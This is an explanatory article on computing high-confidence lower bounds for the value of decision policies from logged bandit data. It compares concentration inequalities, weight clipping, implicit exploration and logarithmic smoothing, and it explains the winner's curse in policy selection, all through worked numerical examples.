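# High-confidence lower bounds on the value of decision policies learned from logged data

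## What does a lower bound on a policy's value promise?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records that a different rule produced. For example, an online shop might record what it knew about each visitor, which product it showed and whether the visitor clicked. Suppose an engineer then proposes a new rule for choosing products. Running the rule would show how good it is, but a bad rule loses money while it runs, and in medicine, where the same methods apply, it can harm patients. Estimating the rule's performance from the old records avoids that risk, but the estimate may be far off. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed computing a lower bound instead, a number that falls at or below the new rule's true performance in, say, at least 95% of the sets of records that could have arisen.

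### The log, the new policy and its value

The simplest setting is the offline contextual bandit, in which no decision affects later ones. For each case, the system observes a *context* X, which is everything it knows about the case. It then takes an *action* A from a finite list and receives a *reward* R between 0 and 1, where larger is better. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each context. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The *logging policy* μ produced the recorded decisions, and the *target policy* π is the one we want to evaluate.

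Each record in the log holds the context, the action, the reward and the *propensity* μ(A | X), which is the logging policy's probability of taking the recorded action in the recorded context. Reinforcement-learning researchers tend to call this a logging or behaviour probability and economists a propensity, but the two correspond mathematically (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). The experimenter often knows the propensities exactly when the log comes from an online experiment or a bandit algorithm (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022, *Policy learning "without" overlap*). Hospital records lack them because nobody wrote down the probability with which a doctor chose a drug.

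Suppose a log holds 10,000 records of a choice between two actions. The logging policy chose action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, whatever the context. The target policy, which nobody has run, always chooses B. The log has 1,000 B records, of which 600 have reward 1 and 400 have reward 0.

What "always B" is worth depends partly on the 9,000 cases in which the system chose A, and for those the log is silent about B. Causal inference supplies a notation for the missing part. Each case has a *potential reward* R(a) for every action a, and the log reveals only the potential reward of the action taken. The *value* of a policy is the average reward its choices would bring over the population the log came from:

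V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) R(a) ].

The value of "always B" is E[R(B)]. *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) describes a policy's value as the answer to a counterfactual question: what would have happened if π had been in use while the log was being collected? That answer is also a forecast only if future cases resemble past ones.

A policy's value is an average, so it can be high even if outcomes are bad for some group of cases. It also averages the rewards recorded in the log, which may not measure what anyone cares about. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, study treatment rules whose recorded rewards run higher than the true benefit, as a surrogate endpoint in a trial might. (PAC-Bayes is a family of bounds for policies that pick a decision rule at random.) They subtract an allowance for the exaggeration from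 each reward before computing the bound. Without some such correction, a bound can be valid for the recorded reward but not for the true benefit.

### Estimating the value by reweighting the log

"Always B" agrees with the logged action in only a tenth of the records. The remedy is to count each of those records ten times. In general, the *importance weight* of a record is the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity, W = π(A | X) / μ(A | X), and the inverse-propensity-weighted or *IPW estimate* is the average of weight times reward over the n records:

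V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ Rᵢ.

In the example, a B record has weight 1/0.1 = 10 and an A record has weight 0/0.9 = 0. The 600 rewarded B records contribute 10 each and all other records contribute 0, so the average is 6,000/10,000 = 0.60.

This estimate is right on average, and the reason takes two lines. Average first over the logging policy's choice of action within a context, then over contexts:

E[W R] = E[ Σₐ μ(a | X) · (π(a | X) / μ(a | X)) · E[R(a) | X, A = a] ]

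= E[ Σₐ π(a | X) · E[R(a) | X] ] = V(π).

An action that the logging policy rarely took appears rarely in the log, and dividing by its propensity corrects for this.

The step from the first line to the second rests on assumptions about how the log was generated. *Absolute continuity* requires the target policy to give zero probability to any action that the logging policy could never have taken in that context. *Positivity*, or overlap, requires every relevant action to have had a non-zero chance of appearing in the log. *Unconfoundedness* requires the logged action to be independent of the potential rewards given the recorded context, which allows E[R(a) | X] to replace E[R(a) | X, A = a]. For one fixed target policy, absolute continuity and positivity are nearly equivalent. They differ when a learner may return any policy in a large class, because the log then has to cover the actions of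 every policy in that class.

Another way to fill in the missing rewards is to fit a model that predicts reward from context and action, then apply it to the new policy's choices. Its predictions are less noisy than importance weights. But a model of the wrong form has a bias that may not shrink as the log grows, as Agarwal and Kakade point out, so a bound based on the model alone would need some guarantee about the size of that bias. Most bounds that need no such guarantee start from the IPW estimate or a related one.

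Weighting the records makes the estimate noisy. If the true value of "always B" is 0.60, the IPW estimate from 10,000 such records has a standard deviation of about 0.024, so different logs would commonly give estimates anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. Running "always B" on 10,000 fresh cases would give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.005. The IPW estimate varies more because each rewarded B record has a weight of 10, so a few dozen more or fewer of them, by chance, move the estimate by several hundredths.

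### What the 1 − δ refers to

An estimate that is right on average will be too high in roughly half of the logs that could have arisen in this example. A *lower confidence bound* (LCB) is a number L, which the analyst computes from the log, with the property that

Pr( L ≤ V(π) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is an error rate that the analyst picks beforehand, often 0.05. The inequality must hold whatever the unknown distribution of contexts and rewards happens to be, within the stated assumptions.

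*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) distinguishes the random quantities from the fixed ones. The target policy, its true value and δ are fixed. The log is random, because another month of the same logging policy would have brought other cases and other draws of A and B, and L is random because it depends on the log. The probability in the definition is therefore taken over possible logs. If we repeatedly collected logs of 10,000 records from the same population under the same logging policy and used a 95% procedure to compute L from each, in the long run at most about fifty in every thousand values of L would lie above V(π).

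Once a particular log has been collected, nothing random remains. Thomas imagines an executive who asks a researcher for a 95% bound on a new policy and gets the answer 0.8. The researcher can correctly report that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound on the policy's performance. It would be wrong to say that the performance is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because it either is at least 0.8 or is not.

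An extreme example shows why this matters. A procedure could ignore the log, roll a twenty-sided die, and report L = 1 if the die shows 20 and L = 0 otherwise. No value lies below 0, so the bound is too high at most 5% of the time, and the procedure meets the definition of a 95% LCB for every policy. But when the die shows 20, nobody should be 95% sure that the policy earns the maximum reward in every case. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) make the same point in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, using an interval that contains either every number or none. They use the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for inferring the probability that one computed interval is right from the procedure's success rate, and they quote Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals, denying that this inference is allowed. Getting a probability for this policy, given this log,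 also requires a prior opinion about how good such policies tend to be.

Even trained people often misread the confidence level as a probability about the observed interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) covers about twelve studies, with over 5,700 participants, that tested how students, researchers and clinicians read confidence intervals. This misreading was among the common errors, and more experience did not consistently help. In one of the studies, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that six statements about an interval were all false. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, so the 2% may understate people's understanding, but surveys with different questions also found widespread misunderstanding.

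### An estimate minus a penalty

The die procedure is valid and useless. A useful bound stays close to the true value while keeping its error rate, and the usual way to get one is to start from the estimate and subtract something:

L = V̂(π) − penalty.

The penalty comes from a concentration inequality, a theorem about how far an average can stray from its expectation, and it shrinks towards zero as the log grows. The guarantee applies to V̂(π) minus the penalty, not to V̂(π) itself. If the penalty in the running example were 0.04, the analyst could say with 95% confidence that the policy's value is at least 0.56, but could not say the same of 0.60.

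The size of the penalty varies enormously. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh recorded 100,000 runs of a standard test problem in which a simulated car has to get out of a valley, and used them to bound the value of a policy that had not produced them. The estimate was 0.191, and their method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154. A textbook inequality applied to the same runs gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is valid but uninformative because the value was already known to be at least 0.

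The definition also allows methods that err less often than δ, since it requires a success rate of *at least* 1 − δ. Thomas tested two exact inequalities on artificial data with the kind of long upper tail that importance weights produce, using samples of up to 2,000. The permitted error rate was 5%, but neither bound exceeded the true mean in a million trials. Approximate methods such as the bootstrap, which resamples the log to estimate the noise, give higher bounds from the same data, but their error rate is only approximately δ. In the same experiment, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly over 5%.

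### One formula and three tasks

*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three tasks for logged data. Evaluation means assessing one policy, fixed in advance. Selection means trying to choose the best policy from a finite list. Learning means searching a class of policies that may be infinite, as when an algorithm tunes the weights of a neural network. The paper writes rewards as negative costs, so its upper bounds on risk correspond to lower bounds on value.

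The analyst can apply the same formula, V̂(π) minus a penalty, in all three cases. If the analyst settled on "always B" before opening the log, the estimate is 0.60 and the LCB satisfies the definition. If the analyst instead tried two hundred policies on the log and "always B" scored highest, the log still holds 1,000 B records with 600 rewards, so the estimate and the penalty are unchanged. But the 95% confidence level no longer applies to the selected policy, because the search favoured policies whose estimates were high by chance.

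In symbols, the difference is where "for every policy" stands. A bound for evaluation satisfies

for every π: Pr( L(π) ≤ V(π) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and under this condition each policy can have its own unlucky 5% of logs. With enough policies, nearly every log may be unlucky for one of them, and a search for the highest number is good at finding that one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, work through the smallest case: an analyst who tests two policies on the same data and accepts whichever passes can go wrong with probability up to 2δ. A *simultaneous bound* satisfies the stronger condition

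Pr( for every π: L(π) ≤ V(π) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

so that in at least 95% of logs all the bounds hold together and the analyst may pick any policy by any method. Jin and colleagues build their learning method on a penalty of this kind. An LCB that remains valid for the policy finally chosen, however the stated procedure chose it, is a *certificate*. A simultaneous bound yields one, and so does testing the chosen policy on records that played no part in choosing it. A certificate does not imply that the chosen policy is the best in the class, or anywhere near it.

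### When to switch

The lower bound L is usually used to decide whether to replace the current policy, normally the logging policy μ, with a new policy π. The rule is to switch only if L exceeds V(μ). If π is no better than μ, the rule can trigger a switch only when L > V(μ) ≥ V(π), which means the bound has failed, and this happens with probability at most δ. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) defines a sound rule by this property and gives the example of a team that has trained a new dialogue policy and has a log of conversations from the old one.

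If the current policy earns 0.55 in the running example, an estimate of 0.60 for "always B" gives a lower bound above that value only if the penalty is below 0.05. The current policy's value is also uncertain, but much less so, because that policy produced the log. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, treat it as known up to a small error that shrinks with the square root of the log's length. To account for that error, an analyst can compare L with an upper bound on the current policy's value, splitting δ between the two bounds. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) contains formulas for both. Wang bounds the difference between the two policies' values directly. The average of (W − 1)R is V(π) − V(μ), and in the example (W − 1)R is +9 for a rewarded B record and −1 for a rewarded A record.

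When the bound falls below the required threshold, Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin advise keeping the current system and collecting more data, and the algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* returns "No Solution Found". Neither outcome is evidence that the new policy is worse, because a short log or a large importance weight can keep the bound below the threshold even when the new policy is much better.

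δ limits how often a policy that is no better than the current one passes the test. The share of such policies among those that pass also depends on how many good ones there were to begin with, so passing a test with δ = 0.05 doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the switch was right. For example, a thousand teams might each follow a sound rule with δ = 0.05 to test one new policy on their own log, when only 20 of the policies are real improvements. If all 20 pass and 5% of the other 980 pass by luck, 69 teams switch, and 49 of them have gained nothing or made things worse.

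## How is the bound computed for one policy fixed in advance?

Suppose the analyst chose "always B" before opening the log of 10,000 records. The IPW estimate is 0.60, and we still need the penalty to subtract from it. The weighted rewards Zᵢ = WᵢRᵢ are independent draws with mean V(π), so in principle we could get the penalty from any theorem about averages of independent numbers. These theorems give very different penalties for the same log, mostly because they handle large importance weights differently.

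### Why large weights are the difficulty

If the logging policy picked uniformly among K actions and the target policy is deterministic, every record whose action matches the target policy's choice has weight K. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) studies catalogues of up to a million items and notes that small propensities can give inverse-propensity methods very high variance.

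Weights that are both very large and very rare harm the estimate most. In a variant of the example, the logging policy chose B with probability 0.001 in one context out of a hundred and with probability 0.1 elsewhere, as before. B still earns 0.6 on average everywhere. A B record from one of the special contexts has a weight of 1,000, so in a log of 10,000 records, a single rewarded one raises the estimate by 1,000/10,000 = 0.1. Such a log has about 100 records from the special contexts but averages only 0.1 B records from them, so about nine logs in ten contain none. Yet these B records roughly double the variance of the weighted reward, from 5.6 to 11.6.

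We call this variant the uneven log. If the analyst has a typical uneven log, with 594 rewarded B records of weight 10 and no records of weight 1,000, its IPW estimate is 0.594.

### Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, applies to independent numbers between 0 and a known maximum b. It gives the lower bound

L = V̂(π) − b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

In the original example, b is 10, the largest weight times the largest reward. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.122 and the bound is 0.478. The penalty is this large because the formula must hold for the worst distribution on the interval from 0 to b. That distribution puts half its probability at each end and has a standard deviation of 5, while the actual standard deviation of the weighted rewards is about 2.4.

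For the uneven log, the same formula gives −11.6. The log contains no weight above 10, but b is 1,000, the largest weight that could have occurred.

A better bound uses the variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, start from Bennett's inequality, whose penalty for numbers between 0 and b with variance σ² is

√( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ) + b ln(1/δ) / (3n).

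If the analyst knew that σ² was 5.64, the bound for the original example would be 0.541. The true variance is unknown, though, so Maurer and Pontil prove a second inequality that limits how far the true standard deviation can exceed the one in the sample. Each inequality gets half of δ. Combining them gives the *empirical Bernstein* bound, which the analyst can compute from the log and b alone:

L = V̂(π) − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

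where s² is the sample variance. In the original example the two penalties are 0.065 and 0.009, so the bound is 0.527. Having to estimate the variance costs about 0.014.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) distinguishes Hoeffding-type bounds, which depend on the largest weight, from Bernstein-type bounds, which depend on the weights' second moment (the average squared weight). But the largest weight still appears in the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound. For the uneven log, that term is 0.86 and the bound is −0.33. The term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the other term, but the analyst would need about 860,000 records to bring it below 0.01.

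### A bias in the safe direction

A lower bound can be valid even if the estimate behind it is too low on average. If we replace each weighted reward Zᵢ with a smaller number hᵢ that is still at least 0, the mean of the hᵢ is at most V(π). Any valid lower bound on that mean is therefore also a valid lower bound on V(π), though the replacement can make it looser. Sakhi and colleagues build a family of bounds this way, and their theorem covers every way of shrinking the weighted rewards that keeps hᵢ between 0 and Zᵢ.

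The trade-off is attractive because the IPW estimate's errors are lopsided. Weighted rewards are never negative, so one unusual record can push the average far above the true value but not far below it. A lower bound fails only when the estimate is much too high. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, conclude that nobody should use two-sided inequalities for these estimators when rewards are positive, because a symmetric interval treats both tails as equally heavy.

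*Clipping* is the oldest way of using this freedom. The analyst chooses a cap M and replaces each weight W with min(W, M). In the uneven log, a cap of 10 lowers the expected estimate by less than 0.006, because the special contexts are only 1% of cases. It also reduces b from 1,000 to 10, and the empirical Bernstein bound rises from −0.33 to 0.521. In the original example, no weight exceeds 10, so the same cap changes nothing. A lower cap would hurt, since M = 5 would halve the estimate to 0.30.

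*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a paper on ad placement, uses a harsher version that sets every weight above the cap to zero. It set the cap at the fifth-largest weight in the data. This gave consistent results in practice, although, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges, the theory requires fixing the cap before seeing the data. Clipping is also used for sequences of decisions, where weights multiply.

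Unlike a lower bound, an upper bound has to allow for whatever the cap removed. With rewards of at most 1, the missing part is at most one minus the average clipped weight, or about 0.01 in the uneven log. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* uses this quantity as a diagnostic. If it is large, the logging policy tried the new policy's actions too rarely, and the data should be collected differently. If it is small but the statistical error is large, more data of the same kind will help.

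*Implicit exploration* adds a constant γ to every propensity, replacing π(A | X)/μ(A | X) by π(A | X)/(μ(A | X) + γ), so no weight can exceed 1/γ. With γ = 0.005, a weight of 10 becomes 9.5 and a weight of 1,000 becomes 167. Neu and co-workers introduced the method in 2014 and 2015 for bandit algorithms that learn while they act. It gets its name because its effect resembles mixing some uniform exploration into the logging policy.

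Gabbianelli and colleagues give the lower bound

L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / (μ(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) + γ) ] Rᵢ − ln(1/δ) / (2γn).

The penalty contains neither the largest weight nor the variance, so the policy affects the bound only through the estimate and its downward bias. In the original example, γ = 0.005 lowers the estimate from 0.600 to 0.571, and subtracting the penalty of 0.030 gives a bound of 0.541. For the uneven log the bound is 0.536, and the analyst doesn't need to choose a cap or know how small the propensities can get.

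### Self-normalised weights

The IPW estimate for "always B" is noisy for two reasons. The number of B records varies from log to log, and so does the share of them that earn a reward. Dividing by the sum of the weights in place of n removes the first source of noise:

V̂_SN(π) = Σᵢ WᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ.

In the original example, this *self-normalised* estimate is the share of B records with a reward, 600/1,000. Its standard deviation is about 0.015, compared with 0.024 for the IPW estimate, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², is a common measure of the information in a weighted sample. Here it is 1,000, the number of B records.

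The estimate is no longer an average of independent terms, so the inequalities above don't apply to it. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, turn to the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of any function of independent inputs. The idea is to replace one record at a time with a fresh draw, see how much the estimate changes, and add up the squared changes. Their bound has the form

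L = B · (V̂_SN(π) − ε) − √( x / (2n) ),

and it holds with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ. The term ε comes from the summed squared changes. The factor B, at most 1, corrects for the bias that division by a random sum introduces, and the last term allows for chance in which contexts arrived.

Computing ε and B requires the expected behaviour of weights that the log doesn't contain. Kuzborskij and colleagues simulate these weights by repeatedly drawing new actions from the logging policy in the recorded contexts. The analyst therefore needs the logging policy's probability for every action in each context, not just for the recorded action. Their theorem also assumes "one-hot" rewards, meaning that in every context exactly one action earns 1 and all others earn 0, as when a classifier guesses a label. The estimate is more stable than IPW, but the inequality around it is loose. If the original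 example met the one-hot condition, their formula would give a bound of about 0.40 at δ = 0.05, below even Hoeffding's.

### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi and colleagues asked which way of shrinking the weighted rewards makes the bound tightest, and arrived at a logarithm. Their estimate is

V̂_λ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/λ) · ln( 1 + λWᵢRᵢ ),

where λ > 0 is a constant that the analyst fixes in advance. When λWᵢRᵢ is small the logarithm hardly changes the weighted reward, and when it is large the reduction is severe. With λ = 0.01, a weighted reward of 10 becomes 9.5 and one of 1,000 becomes 240. As λ approaches 0 the formula returns to the IPW estimate.

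The proof works through the *moment-generating function*, the expected value of an exponential of the random quantity. Most concentration inequalities come from bounding this function. For raw weighted rewards that is awkward because the exponential of a weight of 1,000 is astronomically large, so the usual proofs fall back on a known maximum. Taking the logarithm first cancels the exponential:

E[ exp( ln(1 + λZ) ) ] = E[ 1 + λZ ] = 1 + λV(π).

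This is an equality, and it holds however large the weights are. Now divide 1 + λZᵢ by 1 + λV(π) for each record and multiply the n ratios together. Each ratio has mean 1 and the records are independent, so the product

M = Πᵢ (1 + λZᵢ) / (1 + λV(π))

also has mean 1. It is never negative. Markov's inequality then applies: a non-negative random number with mean 1 is at least 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, M is below 1/δ. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by n gives

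(1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + λZᵢ) − ln(1 + λV(π)) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

Only V(π) is unknown here. Solving for it gives the lower bound

L = (1/λ) · [ exp( λV̂_λ(π) − ln(1/δ)/n ) − 1 ].

Because eˣ − 1 ≥ x, this is at least V̂_λ(π) − ln(1/δ)/(λn), which has the usual form of an estimate minus a penalty.

In the original example with λ = 0.01, the 600 rewarded records give V̂_λ = 0.06 × 100 × ln(1.1) = 0.572. Subtracting ln(20)/100 = 0.030 leaves 0.542, and the final exponential step raises it to 0.543. For the uneven log, the same λ gives 0.538.

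A small λ leaves the estimate almost unbiased but makes the penalty large, and a large λ does the reverse. For the original example, λ = 0.001 would give a bound of 0.297 and λ = 0.1 a bound of 0.422. Smaller errors in choosing λ matter less. Halving it from 0.01 to 0.005 gives 0.526, and doubling it to 0.02 gives 0.535. Sakhi and colleagues use λ = 1/√n in their evaluation experiments, which is 0.01 for a log of this length. The derivation treats λ as a constant, so trying several values and keeping the highest bound would need a correction.

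They also show that this dependence on λ gives the usual 1/√n rate. The downward bias is at most λ times the second moment of the weighted reward, and the penalty is proportional to 1/(λn), so both shrink in proportion to 1/√n when λ is of order 1/√n. The smoothed estimate has variance at most V(π)/(λn) for any λ above 0, even if the IPW estimate has infinite variance.

Both earlier ways of shrinking weights can be derived from the logarithm. Since ln(1 + y) is at least y − y²/2 for positive y, the analyst can replace the logarithm with a weighted reward minus a multiple of its square. The best version of that bound first caps the product of weight and reward at 1/λ, so Sakhi and colleagues obtain a form of clipping by solving an optimisation problem. Ordinary clipping caps the weight alone, which matches their solution only when rewards are 0 or 1. Another inequality, ln(1 + y) ≥ y/(1 +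 y/2), leads to implicit exploration with γ = λ/2. Neither replacement exceeds the logarithm, so at matching parameters the logarithmic bound is at least as high as the other two. In the original example it differs from the implicit exploration bound by only 0.002, because "always B" is deterministic and its rewards are 0 or 1. The difference is larger for policies that spread their probability over many actions and for short logs.

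The logarithm isn't linear in the policy's probabilities, so PAC-Bayes uses a linear variant.

### How tight the bounds were in experiments

Sakhi and colleagues turned classification datasets into simulated logs so that they could compare the bounds with a known policy value. An example's features are the context, the possible labels are the actions, and the correct label has the highest expected reward. One experiment used kropt, a chess-endgame dataset with 18 labels. The correct label earned a reward with probability 0.8 and any other label with probability 0.2. The logging policy favoured a wrong label in some contexts, and the target policy chose the correct label almost every time.

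The table gives the relative gap, which is the distance between the bound and the true value, divided by the true value. A gap of 0 would mean that the bound equals the true value, and a gap of 1 means that the bound is 0, a lower bound the analyst already had without any data.

| Records in the log | Efron–Stein, self-normalised | Empirical Bernstein, clipped | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
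|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| 1,024 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 0.226 | 0.213 |
| 4,096 | 0.472 | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

The target policy's value is about 0.80. With 256 records, logarithmic smoothing guaranteed a value of at least about 0.51, while empirical Bernstein guaranteed only about 0.07. With 16,384 records, the bounds were about 0.77 and 0.69. Empirical Bernstein needed more than 2,000 records to get as close to the true value as logarithmic smoothing did with 256. At every sample size, logarithmic smoothing differed much less from implicit exploration than from empirical Bernstein.

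The Efron–Stein bound did worst throughout. Kuzborskij and colleagues reported that it beat its main competitors in their tests, but those tests predate the implicit exploration and logarithmic smoothing bounds for logged data. The noisy rewards in the kropt experiment also break the one-hot condition in Kuzborskij and colleagues' theorem, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the bound there.

A wider comparison combined 11 datasets with three logging policies, three noise levels and five target policies, for roughly 500 scenarios. Logarithmic smoothing had the smallest average gap on every dataset. The size of the log mattered more than the choice among the better bounds. On ecoli, a dataset of 336 records, the average gap was 0.573 for logarithmic smoothing, 0.676 for implicit exploration, and 1.00 for both the Efron–Stein and empirical Bernstein bounds. On kropt, which has 28,056 records,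 the four averages ranged from 0.060 to 0.224.

The five target policies ranged from nearly deterministic to fairly spread out. For the most deterministic policy, the average gap was 0.308 with logarithmic smoothing and 0.332 with implicit exploration. For the most spread-out policy, the gaps were 0.323 and 0.432, as the theory predicts. The inventors of logarithmic smoothing ran these simulations with exact propensities and independent records. But the advantage of logarithmic smoothing over implicit exploration at matching parameters has been proved mathematically, so it doesn't depend on the choice of datasets.

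### Normal approximation and the bootstrap

The most common confidence bound in applied statistics comes from the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent numbers are approximately normally distributed. At δ = 0.05 it is

L = V̂(π) − 1.645 · s / √n.

For the original example, this gives 0.561, well above the 0.543 from logarithmic smoothing. The logarithmic bound would need about 21,000 records, a little over twice as many, to be as close to the estimate. The example has enough rewarded records that the bootstrap would give a similar bound.

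The higher number, 0.561, is trustworthy in this case. The weighted rewards take only two values, so the number of rewarded B records has a binomial distribution, and an exact binomial calculation also gives 0.561. Much of the gap between 0.561 and 0.543 arises because the formula that gives 0.543 has to hold for every distribution of weights and rewards, at every log length.

A normal or bootstrap bound lacks that generality. Its error rate approaches δ as the log grows, but may exceed δ for the log the analyst has. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* warns that the central limit theorem fails when the weights give the estimate infinite variance, and that a very large but finite variance can make convergence too slow to justify such intervals. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) describes existing confidence intervals for policy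 values as poorly calibrated in small and medium samples, and therefore develops a Bayesian alternative.

In the uneven log example, the true standard deviation of the IPW estimate is 0.034, but a typical log has no record of weight 1,000, so the standard deviation computed from it is 0.024. The bootstrap can't correct this underestimate because it only redraws records already in the log.

When rewards are non-negative, missing high-weight records affect lower bounds less than upper bounds. Those records could only have raised the estimate, so a log without them tends to give an estimate that is slightly too low. When one appears, it raises both the estimate and the measured noise. For example, a single rewarded record of weight 1,000 would raise the IPW estimate to 0.694 but lower the normal lower bound to 0.525. An analyst with a long log and moderate weights may reasonably prefer the normal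 approximation for a low-stakes decision. The finite-sample bounds are safer if the chance of error must not exceed 5%, or if a few records carry much of the total weight.

### Doubly robust estimates

A model that predicts rewards can reduce the noise without taking over the estimate. Let q(x, a) be the model's prediction for action a in context x. The *doubly robust* estimate averages the predictions for the target policy's choices and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors:

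V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | Xᵢ) q(Xᵢ, a) + Wᵢ (Rᵢ − q(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) ].

With known propensities, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased for any reward model fixed beforehand or fitted on separate data, though a poor model adds noise. It is called doubly robust because, when the propensities are also estimated, it still converges to the right value if either the propensities or the reward model is correct. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* notes that when the reward model is correct, the mean squared error reaches the theoretical minimum in large samples.

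Suppose the analyst had a model before seeing the log, and it predicted 0.6 for B in every context. In the original example, an A record then contributes 0.6, a rewarded B record contributes 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6, and an unrewarded B record contributes 0.6 − 10 × 0.6 = −5.4. The average is still 0.60, but the variance per record falls from 5.6 to 2.4. The contributions still span a range of 10, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies after a shift. It gives 0.549, which is higher than the 0.543 from logarithmic smoothing without a model.

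Implicit exploration and logarithmic smoothing rely on weighted rewards that are never below 0, but doubly robust estimates can have negative contributions. Sakhi and colleagues say their argument doesn't cover these estimates. In the uneven log, an unrewarded B record of weight 1,000 would contribute 0.6 − 600 = −599.4. With λ = 0.01, the logarithmic formula would then require taking the logarithm of a negative number.

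Clipping also no longer guarantees a downward bias. If the model is too optimistic about B in the special contexts, the records that would correct it have the largest weights, and capping those weights leaves the estimate too high on average. For example, a prediction of 0.9 where the truth is 0.6 would produce an upward bias of about 0.003 with a cap of 10. An analyst who knows how common the special contexts are can subtract an allowance for this bias. With a prediction of 0.6 everywhere, a typical uneven log and an allowance of 0.01, the empirical Bernstein bound is still about 0.54. The normal approximation does not protect against the model's mistake, because nine logs in ten contain no record that could reveal it.

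## Why does the bound fail for a policy chosen on the same data, and how is it repaired?

An analyst who searches a log for the best policy tends to find one whose estimate is too high. This is the *winner's curse*. Suppose the analyst compares 100 candidate policies, each with a true value of 0.60. Suppose also that each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.024, like that of "always B" in the running example, and, for now, that the errors are independent. On average, the highest of the 100 estimates is about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner's estimate is about 0.06 too high.

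Subtracting the usual penalty does not fix this. The normal 95% bound lies 0.039 below the estimate, which leaves the winner with a bound of about 0.62, still above its true value. The winner's bound holds only if none of the 100 estimates is more than 0.039 too high. Each estimate meets this condition with probability 0.95, so all of them meet it with probability 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%. The logarithmic smoothing bound is more cautious, but in this example it is still too high in about half of logs for the winner of 100 independent candidates, compared with only about 0.7% for a single fixed policy.

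Candidates evaluated on the same log have correlated errors, which makes the winner's curse less severe. Two policies that choose B in nearly the same contexts depend on nearly the same records, so their estimates are too high or too low together. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's estimate would be about 0.043 too high on average, and the normal bound would hold about 44% of the time. Choosing among a hundred copies of one policy would produce no curse. The curse is also weak when one candidate is far better than the rest, because that candidate wins even if its estimate is too low.

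Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the error in the chosen policy's estimate from the *regret*, which is the value lost by choosing the wrong policy. Suppose the chosen policy has an estimated value of 0.66 and a true value of 0.60, while the best candidate's true value is 0.62. The estimate is 0.06 too high, and the regret is 0.02. A certificate protects against the overestimate but does not reduce the regret.

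Subtracting the average bias of 0.06 would give another estimate that is too high about half the time, so it would not give a certificate either. Berman and colleagues add that bias corrections usually make the estimate noisier, so it is harder to show that a new option beats the current one.

### Paying for every candidate

The simplest repair uses the *union bound*, which is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. With 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, the analyst computes each bound at an error rate of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The chance that any of the bounds fails is then at most 0.05, so together they form a simultaneous bound that covers whichever candidate the analyst picks. Statisticians call this equal division of δ the Bonferroni correction.

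In the logarithmic smoothing formula, the correction replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ), which raises that term from 3.0 to 7.6. With λ = 0.01, the bound for "always B" falls from 0.543 to 0.497. Part of that loss is avoidable, because λ = 0.01 suits a single policy. An analyst who knows beforehand that there will be 100 candidates can set λ to 0.016 and get a bound of 0.511.

The bound falls slowly as the number of candidates grows, because that number enters through a logarithm. With λ adjusted in advance, the bound would be about 0.49 for 10,000 candidates and about 0.47 for a million. The count has to include every policy the analyst could have chosen, not just those examined. An analyst who examines only three policies, but uses the log to pick them, has to count the whole list they came from. With infinitely many policies, each one's equal share of δ would be zero, and PAC-Bayes offers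 one way around that.

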